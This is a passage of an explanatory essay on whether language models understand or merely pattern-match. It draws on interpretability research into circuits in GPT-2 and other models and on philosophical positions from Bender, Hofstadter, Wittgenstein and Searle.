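Ordinary training may not be the main cause of the patchwork either. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to evolve networks toward existing Picbreeder pictures. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target was part of the problem. The bred skull inherited its symmetry from ancestors that were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

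### Many circuits for one task

Large networks have too many units for anyone to inspect them all as pictures, so researchers usually look for the circuit that performs a particular task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 has many such circuits for the single task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name ("Mary").

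The researchers treated GPT-2 as a network of about 32,500 connections between its parts. They used a search program to look for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off. They then ran the search again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. Each gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, the circuits still averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

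Chen and colleagues propose that many different combinations of a transformer's parts can produce nearly the same total because the parts add their contributions together. Suppose ten connections each add one point to the right name, and the model answers correctly if that name leads by at least three points. Any three connections are then enough, so there are 120 possible circuits of the smallest size. None of the 120 is the real circuit, because the model normally uses all ten connections.

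The 11 shared connections don't seem to be an essential core. Three of them alone could do the task with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of these three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. But when the researchers divided the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each group that used none of the three.

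The circuits might all follow one rule, such as "give the name that appeared only once", through different connections, so these results do not show that GPT-2 has many methods for choosing the name. Chen and colleagues compared the connections but did not work out which rule each circuit follows. Their search could also have assembled a working circuit that the model does not normally use as a unit, because the number of possible settings for 32,500 switches has more than 9,700 digits. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful but that none should be called *the* mechanism for the task.

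The opposite mistake, taking two mechanisms for one, may be worse when the goal is to tell a general rule from a collection of special cases. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, using the names task and a sequence-completion task. On a scale where a disabled model scores 0, the circuit for sequences scored −0.47 on names, but a circuit found with an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.63 on each. Someone who saw only the second circuit and its scores might think that GPT-2 had a general mechanism for both tasks.

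Whether two tasks share a mechanism can also depend on the size of the parts researchers compare. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits for different tasks share many of their larger components. In Google's Gemma-2 models, one method gave identical circuits for the names task and a task in Boolean logic. At the level of individual neurons, the circuits hardly overlapped, except for one pair of closely related tasks. The evidence for Llama's shared adder is stronger than most because it holds for individual neurons.

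### Several explanations of one circuit

Even when researchers agree on a circuit, they may disagree about what it computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. One network learned the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There is more than one way to compute it:

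- Check that at least one input is 1, and that they are not both 1.
- Check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

Both procedures are right for all four possible inputs, but they have different intermediate steps.

The network had two inner layers of three units each. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, partly because an interpretation has to specify which levels of activity count as "yes". Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If any activity above 0 counts as "yes", the unit computes "at least one". If only 2 counts, it computes "both".

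The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each would fit. Using interventions as the test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. More than one algorithm can therefore pass this test perfectly on the same network.

As the networks' inner layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four operations.

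XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so a table of the answers is about as short as a rule and little distinguishes the two. An explanation of the modular addition network has to account for 12,769 inputs. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

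An explanation may not have to be unique. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which describe the same motions in different terms and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that works. Both procedures for XOR are general rules, so we don't have to choose between them to decide whether the network uses a general rule. Having more than one explanation is a serious problem only if a general rule and a set of stored cases fit the same network equally well.

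### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this claim is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, even under interventions.

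Two of the assumptions matter most. The first is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. The second is that, for each possible answer, every layer has some state that would produce it. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the network's state, calculate the algorithm's answer after the intervention, and pick a state that makes the network produce that answer. The map therefore does all the calculation that the researchers attribute to the network.

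Someone could use the same trick to "find" the formula d = ½gt² in a table of falling distances. They would need a translation manual that paired every entry with the steps of the calculation and specified which entry to look up instead if a step changed. The manual would be at least as long as the table, and the formula would be in the manual.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice with the names task and a family of language models called Pythia. Their algorithm identifies the order of the names, then chooses one. With a small neural network as the map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. These models have random weights and can't do the task, so the match reflects what the map learned rather than the models' own methods.

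The results made more sense when the researchers allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the list of numbers inside a network but not transform it in more complicated ways. The match then improved roughly as the model's ability did, and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

#### A limit on complexity

A fit is informative only if it is simple, as with Leibniz's scattered dots, and here the map has to be simple as well as the algorithm. One reasonable requirement is that the two together be much shorter than a list of the answers they explain, which would rule out the manual for the table of falls.

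Nobody has found a principled place to set the limit. Linear maps are a common choice, but there is evidence that networks encode some information in other ways, so a strict limit could hide a real mechanism. In some of the tests by Sutter and colleagues, even a linear map matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, which suggests that the map itself contributed to the match. Preferring simpler explanations does not always single one out either. As Méloux and colleagues point out, it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit.

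A second check is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the complicated map with one set of names and tested it with another, the match was poor. The map had apparently learned something specific to the training names. Researchers who interpret networks therefore have to ask of their maps, as well as of the networks, whether they contain a general rule or a record of familiar cases.

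Many of the best experiments on circuits avoid the problem because they do not use a learned map. In one, researchers copied Llama's activations for "6 + 8" into its processing of a question about months, and the model answered "February". They copied the activations unchanged, so a learned map could not have done the addition.

### Present, recruited and in control

Queloz and Beckmann accept that a language model may have no single mechanism for a task. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new group reads the notes earlier groups left and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. The jury gives one verdict, although no juror understood the whole case. Similarly, the layers of a transformer add good and bad partial results to a shared internal state, and the model has to turn them into a single next word.

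Instead of looking for the one place where a model understands something, Queloz and Beckmann ask about "sound circuitry". By this they mean features and circuits that reflect the relevant structure of the subject, and that would give reliable answers if they determined the output. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if four conditions hold:

1. Sound circuitry for the task is present in the model.
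2. The case activates it.
3. The model applies it to the case correctly.
4. It controls the output.

A different circuit may meet these conditions on another occasion. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model's understanding by its *depth*, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and its *hold*, which is how reliably that circuitry takes control. A model that always uses a shallow method may get the same score as one that only sometimes uses a deep method.

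#### What failure and success can show

Two studies suggest that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the right method. Geonhee Kim and colleagues found a circuit that processes arguments by their logical form, alongside mechanisms that respond to what the arguments are about. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if it led to a silly conclusion, such as that some apples are institutions. The circuit for logical form was active, but the other mechanisms outweighed it. In 2025 Daking Rai and colleagues found a similar conflict in models that failed to balance brackets. When they strengthened the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

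The models that learned to navigate Manhattan from taxi directions may be another example. Queloz and Beckmann report that, in work with André Freitas, they recovered an accurate street map from the internal activity of such a model. They trace its errors to a later step, in which the model marks the taxi's position on the map. On unusually long trips or after many detours, the signal marking the position was too weak, and noise could activate the wrong intersection. This would explain why the directions implied impossible streets even though the model contained a good map. But a complicated enough decoder might produce a map from almost any network, so the strength of this evidence depends on how simple the decoder was and whether editing the map inside the model changes the route.

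A right answer isn't reliable evidence that a model has learned a principle either. Leon Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which it did consistently well. Inside the model, they found attention heads that used actors' names to influence the classification before the model had processed the whole review. Swapping an actor's name for one associated with the opposite opinion often reversed the classification.

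Queloz and Beckmann also warn against two mistakes when interpreting internal evidence. One is to conclude that a model is guessing in cases where a known sound circuit is inactive, since another sound circuit may have taken over. The other is to find a crude heuristic and conclude that the model has no sound method. The heuristic may be part of one, as when Claude added 36 and 59 using two partial methods that gave the answer only in combination.

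#### Objections to the account

A defender of a model could misuse this account to excuse any failure by claiming that the model had the right circuit but something else overrode it. Such a claim needs positive evidence. Rai and colleagues provided some by showing that the errors disappeared when they strengthened particular mechanisms.

A model can also have sound circuitry without having learned an abstract principle. Queloz and Beckmann count Claude's diagnosis of preeclampsia as an example of sound circuitry because the connections between the model's features match those between the disease and its symptoms, but Claude may have memorised those connections. Queloz and Beckmann accept that such connections justify trust only in similar cases, and that broader trust requires a more general circuit. Depth, the other property they distinguish, is therefore the one that bears on whether a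 model has learned a principle.

Their definition also requires an "independently warranted interpretation" of the model's internal states. The results on rival explanations and complicated maps show how hard it is to obtain one. With this account, researchers know what to look for, but they still need a limit on how complicated an interpretation may be.

### What remains unexplained

Existing explanations cover only fragments of what language models do. To trace a circuit in a large model, researchers usually build a replacement whose parts are easier to interpret. The replacement only approximates the original. Whatever it misses goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret, and these may contain part of the mechanism.

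Nobody can fully explain how any of the largest models works, and Queloz and Beckmann agree that these models are too complex to reverse-engineer completely. But they argue that a full explanation is often unnecessary, because deciding whether to trust a model with one kind of task requires evidence only about that task. This is reasonable for a narrow task such as adding two numbers. For broader abilities, findings from smaller models show what transformers can learn, but not what a particular larger model has learned.

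Long tasks add another difficulty, because most circuits researchers have traced explain how a model chooses a single word or number. A model that plays an unfamiliar game or proves a theorem makes thousands of these choices, and it uses its earlier output as working notes. Even a perfect explanation of each choice might not show why the plan worked.

Researchers have made some progress on longer reasoning. In 2026 Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found that a reasoning model's written thoughts consist of a small number of recurring moves, such as planning, checking and going back. The internal activity for these moves was already present in the base model, the version without the extra training in reasoning. They then trained a simple program to choose the next move and adjust the base model's activity to match, which closed most of the performance gap between the two models. The base model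 evidently had many of the necessary abilities but did not use them at the right times. These results explain more about how the model organises its reasoning than about how each move works.

Beckmann and Queloz describe the study of networks' internal mechanisms as "pre-paradigmatic", with many interesting results but little agreement on concepts and methods. Even so, AI companies increasingly include evidence about these mechanisms in the reports they publish with new models. Where such evidence is missing, examiners still have to rely on behaviour.

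Another approach is to train networks to be easier to understand. *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026) proposes an extra training objective that rewards regular internal patterns like those found in Picbreeder's small networks. It still describes those networks as perhaps the best examples of such organisation.

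## Is understanding anything more than good pattern matching?

Even a complete account of how a language model works might not settle whether it understands anything, because people disagree about what counts as understanding. Some think a model only reproduces the statistics of its training text. Some reply that human thought is a kind of pattern matching too, and others that understanding is just a broad enough ability. Still others think no procedure is sufficient without contact with the world or conscious experience. These groups would need different evidence to change their minds, and some people could not be persuaded by any experiment.

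### Predicting the next word

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without reference to meaning. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Speakers normally intend to communicate something, and they have some idea of the world and of what their listener is thinking. A model trained on text has never shared a thought with a listener, so Bender and colleagues conclude that its words have no such intent or ideas behind them. In their view, readers find the words meaningful because they are used to text that someone wrote to communicate something.

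Murray Shanahan, whose argument van Dijk (2025) discusses in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, says that someone who types "The capital city of the Netherlands is" into a language model is really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text. "Amsterdam" is the right answer both to that question and to the one about geography, so the answer is no evidence that the model knows any geography. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls such systems agency without intelligence, because they can act successfully without being intelligent at all.

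People who hold this view, often called deflationists, also want everyone to talk differently about these systems. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and classifies language models as machines that generate synthetic media. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do, without cognitive metaphors.

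*AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) defines a deflationary explanation as one that shows something is simpler than it first appeared. For example, ELIZA imitated conversation using simple tricks with wording. "It only predicts the next word" describes a language model's task but not its method, so it only sounds like a deflationary explanation. Someone who knows ELIZA's rules can work out its next reply, but knowing that Claude predicts words doesn't explain how it gets from "36 + 59" to "95". Researchers had to trace its circuits to find that out.

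Grzankowski and colleagues argue that an explanation makes talk of understanding unnecessary only if it competes with the explanation in terms of understanding and is better. "It is just multiplying matrices" doesn't compete, unless "it is just neurons firing" also shows that people don't think. Predicting the next word can itself be a reasoning task. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to solve a small logic problem or have some substitute for solving it.

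The explanation also does badly on the second condition because it predicts so little. A system trained to predict words could have learned superficial associations or a general method, and the training objective alone does not support one hypothesis over the other. Someone who expects a model to fail when the names in a problem change is also assuming that it learned superficial associations.

Bender's appeal to the training data has a similar gap. Companies also train chatbots with rewards that estimate what people prefer, and Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that models learn to represent people's intentions in the process. Researchers therefore need to investigate whether a model represents what its reader is thinking, because the answer does not follow from how the model was trained.

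Deflationists can point to striking failures. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer even when told that the surgeon was male. They were evidently matching the new riddle to the old one. But people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Such mistakes show how a person or model answered on one occasion, not that pattern matching is all they can do.

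### What a doctor needs to know

Queloz and Beckmann object that deflationists need the distinction they reject. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a perplexing case, gets an intriguing diagnosis, and has to decide how far to trust it. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help her, because the same kind of calculation produces both accurate and ludicrous diagnoses.

Someone who avoids the word "understanding" and says only that a medical model matches patterns still has to ask what kind of matching it does. The model might link words that often occur together in medical texts, or it might track how a disease's causes, mechanisms and symptoms depend on one another. If they trust only the second kind, they are drawing the usual distinction between understanding and parroting in different words.

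Other ways of avoiding the word "understanding" also reintroduce the concept. If she asks whether the diagnosis would change as it should when the facts of the disease change, she is using what philosophers call a causal account of understanding. If she asks whether the model's answers about symptoms, treatment and complications fit together, she is using an account of understanding as grasping connections. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument and conclude that a deflationist who draws these distinctions has effectively conceded the debate.

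The argument supports the distinction between learning a general rule and matching patterns better than it supports using the word "understanding". An engineer can ask whether a bridge will carry a load that nobody has put on it before, and whether its strength comes from good design or an unusually strong batch of steel, without saying that the bridge understands loads. Bender could likewise accept that some models follow the structure of a disease and others don't, but deny that any of them means anything by what it writes. She could still trust the diagnosis, and the doctor would still need to know whether the model had a general rule or a store of familiar phrases.

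Evidence could change a deflationist's mind about whether a model contains any representation of the world. Experiments inside models bear on that question, such as the one that changed Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But someone who thinks that words have meaning only if their author intends to share a thought will not be persuaded by a test score, and probably not by the discovery of a circuit inside the model either.

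In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the researcher Hector Zenil describes one school that regards models as parrots and another that thinks general intelligence needs only pattern matching and more data. He used to be somewhere in the middle, but to his surprise he now thinks the second school is more right than he had believed. Yet on his own test of abstraction and prediction, models did poorly as problems of the same type became more complex, and he concluded that they were patching together things they had seen. Occasional slips could also produce this pattern, as they could in the Tower of Hanoi. The test predates the GPT-6 models.

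### Analogy as the core of thought

If pattern matching is enough for intelligence, contrasting it with abstraction may be a mistake. In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander argue that there is no thought without concepts and no concepts without analogies, a thesis quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Hofstadter* (2013). On their view, a mind that finds deep similarities between situations is already thinking.

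In an earlier essay, Hofstadter illustrates this with the word "shadow". The dry land behind a mountain range lies in its rain shadow. After a snowfall, the green patch under a tree could be called a snow shadow. A swimmer whose mother competed in the Olympics may be in her mother's shadow. A war casts a kind of shadow on a population, because people who died in it had no children and fewer births follow for decades. Hofstadter sees no sharp line between the conventional uses and the new ones. He thinks a concept is a package of such analogies, and that recognising anything means matching it inexactly to something in memory.

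His research group extends the idea to all perception. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview* describes a continuum that starts with recognising the colour red. It continues through recognising a mess in the back of a car and a mess in a friend's love life, and near the top it includes seeing the irony when a surgeon is dying of the disease she used to cure. The group also draws no distinction between a memory of one event and a concept formed from many.

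One of its puzzles shows what a deep likeness is. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to? Someone who noticed only that the last letter became *d* would answer *xyd*. Someone who noticed that the last letter moved forward by one would get stuck, because no letter follows *z*. But *abc* starts at the beginning of the alphabet and *xyz* stops at the end, so they mirror each other. The mirror image of moving the last letter forward is moving the first letter back, which gives *wyz*. There is no single correct answer, but *wyz* relies on a relation that covers the whole alphabet.

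A mountain, a tree and a war look nothing alike, but each can block something that flows, so that less of it arrives on the other side. Finding that shared relation is a kind of matching, but it isn't pattern matching in the sense used here. Hofstadter's best examples of analogy are therefore also examples of abstraction. He may be right that the mind uses one process for both, as Tenenbaum suggested about rules and similarity, but a single process can still rely on surface features in one case and on relations in another.

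A continuum also has ends that are easy to tell apart, and an examiner can find out where a system falls between them. The examiner could ask what the "pollen shadow" of a hedge is, a phrase that is probably rare in any training text. It is the strip of ground downwind where little pollen lands. The examiner could then ask what happens if the wind reverses (the strip moves to the other side), if the hedge loses its leaves (the strip becomes less distinct), or if the pollen comes from the hedge itself (the strip may have more pollen than the ground around it). A system that had only connected "shadow" with darkness, or with being behind something, would eventually give a wrong answer, and the number of questions it answered correctly before then would be a rough measure of how much of the relation it had learned.

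Hofstadter's case shows what evidence can change the mind of someone who holds this view. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* recalls that he had strongly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and he decided its words had no meaning because they did not track anything in the world. In a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, he applied the same standard to chatbots. They still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. But so much of their output was coherent and sensible that he felt he had to start assigning meaning to their symbols. To be consistent, he would have to change his mind back if a chatbot's words stopped tracking the world in any systematic way.

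### Understanding as an ability

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man watching someone write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. The man then says, "Now I can go on." The formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to him. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may have thought of nothing in particular and written 41. Wittgenstein points out that the formula could occur to someone who still did not understand the series. Philosophers in this tradition conclude that understanding is closer to being able to do something than to having a particular thing in one's head.

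The same reasoning applies to machines. *Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as much right as a person to be credited with knowing the language, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Turing's test rests on a similar idea. Goldstein and Stanovsky turn this idea into a definition, saying that a model functionally understands a task if it does the task at least as well as a human expert.

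By this definition, computers have understood chess for years. Goldstein and Stanovsky complain that researchers treat a task as a test of understanding until machines master it, then move on to something harder. In one popular language test, the system judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its creators called this ability fundamental to understanding language, but far fewer researchers tested new models on it once scores approached the maximum. Someone who holds the ability view can regard some of this as reasonable, because mastering a task that turns out to need only a narrow skill was never good evidence of a wide one.

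Van Dijk gives a more pragmatic version, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. People can't observe understanding in each other, but they attribute it because it lets them predict behaviour without knowing what billions of brain cells are doing. They would have the same reason to attribute understanding to a model if they could predict its behaviour better by assuming it understood the problem than by assuming it had seen something similar.

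#### The next case

An ability extends beyond any record of success to cases that nobody has tried. Suppose a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing so, so an examiner can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this conclusion holds only for questions from the same source.

The doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example asked the model because the case was unusual, so she can't tell from a 95% score on a medical benchmark whether this is one of the cases it gets wrong. She can't rely on its record with similar patients either, because which patients count as similar depends on which disease this patient has, and that is what she wants to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know about something inside the model that persists from one case to the next.

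A defender of the ability view can accept this and keep the definition. The structure of glass explains why it breaks and gives us reason to expect that an unbroken window would break too, but fragility is still defined by what the glass would do if struck. Likewise, a circuit that carries out a general rule could be excellent evidence of an ability, even if understanding is the ability itself and not the circuit.

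Behavior alone can sometimes be enough evidence of understanding. A short driving test is a reasonable basis for letting someone drive for decades because examiners know from millions of earlier drivers how people who pass usually drive. Nobody has that much experience with any one language model, and developers replace models so quickly that one model's record may be a poor guide to the next.

Goldstein and Stanovsky avoid the problem by imagining a chatbot that passes every possible test. They argue that it could not be a lookup table, because language allows infinitely many meaningful texts and a physical machine can store only finitely many. But as Block pointed out, only finitely many texts are short enough to use in a test, so the argument has to rely on the size of the table instead.

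Of the four groups, people who hold the ability view should be the most willing to change their minds. Anyone who doubted in March 2026 that a model could match people's efficiency at learning unfamiliar games had good reason to reconsider by November. If the same models failed at simple games of a different kind, that would be a reason to think their ability is narrower.

### Contact with the world

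The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line resembling Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so the line does not depict him, however good the likeness. Some people think a language model's use of the word "apple" doesn't refer to apples either, since the model has only been trained on the word among other words. Van Dijk cites a related argument by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who said in 2020 that a model can't learn a language from internet text alone, just as a child can't learn one from the radio.

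In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright argues that models do connect words with meanings. He pictures a map that places animals by deadliness and speed, with the rattlesnake at (8, 3), the scorpion at (5, 2) and the tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A language model places words in a space with thousands of such dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together.

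Wright accepts that such a map only relates words to one another, and that a critic might demand a connection to actual apples. But many models can now process pictures, so a person can point a phone at an apple and the model will name it and suggest desserts. Searle had already rejected this kind of answer, arguing that a camera would only give the man in his Chinese Room more symbols. That objection requires an explanation of why signals from an eye are different.

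Downes (2026) makes a similar complaint in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* about five experts who discussed whether AI could match human intelligence. Bender, for instance, holds that people differ from AI in how they attach meaning to words, but Downes says the experts never explain what makes the difference, and he suspects they don't know.

Anyone who thinks understanding requires only some causal contact with the world can accept that a system understands once engineers add cameras, microphones or robot arms. But such contact has little to do with abstraction. A camera and a stopwatch would connect both LOOK-UP and EQUATION to real falling objects, but LOOK-UP would still be a table.

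### Chatbot Z

A procedure might also lack experience. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. To test how much understanding depends on experience, Goldstein and Stanovsky ask whether an imaginary chatbot called Z understands. Everyone can inspect Z's code, training data and weights. It does at least as well as people on every language test that anyone will ever devise, and it seems to have no experiences.

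People who say Z understands are using the functional definition. People who deny this also require Z to be conscious, a standard Goldstein and Stanovsky call conscious understanding. The two groups could agree completely about what Z does, what is inside it and what it lacks. If they used a separate term for each kind of understanding, they would have nothing left to argue about, so to that extent the dispute is about words.

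Searle's own position shows how easily the two meanings run together. Wright points out that the 1980 paper on the Chinese Room doesn't mention consciousness, but in 2010 Searle described it as having shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. (Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought about a dog is about the dog.)

Other disagreements would remain even if we changed our terms. Some people think that Z is impossible because nothing could pass every test without being conscious, which is a claim about what consciousness does. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. Where they do, he says, the only kind they need is access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a system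 at once, rather than phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be someone.

Goldstein and Stanovsky also go too far when they say consciousness underlies every dispute over whether language models understand. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode can disagree about LOOK-UP and EQUATION without assuming that either program feels anything. Whether a real model has a general rule is also a factual question, which can't be answered by choosing a definition.

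#### Abstraction without consciousness

Evidence of abstraction would not by itself show that a system is conscious. In his 2023 interview, Hofstadter reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew where on it today's systems are. The small network that adds numbers on a circle has a general rule, and its internal activity tracks numbers very reliably, but few people would take that as a sign that it feels anything.

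A lack of abstraction would not rule out consciousness either. Leibniz's dog could suffer from the beating without reasoning about the stick. Similarly, if the large replications are right and infants don't learn the ABA pattern from two minutes of speech, it doesn't follow that infants feel no pain.

Grzankowski and colleagues therefore recommend different standards for different mental states. On an undemanding account, a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the usual effects on behaviour. They think a language model could have beliefs in this sense, and that these would be real mental states even if human beliefs involve more. They are much more cautious about consciousness. Explaining a model's output by its training does little to show that the model can't reason, but it is an alternative to the idea that the model has experiences when it says it does. The training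 text contains many people's descriptions of their feelings, so a model could learn to produce such descriptions without feeling anything.

Better conversation is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, and by design no test of behaviour could show that Z is conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest drawing on neuroscience research on which kinds of brain activity accompany experience. Finding similar activity in a machine might persuade people who think experience depends on how a system is organised, but it would not persuade those who think experience requires a living body. Whether it does is still disputed.
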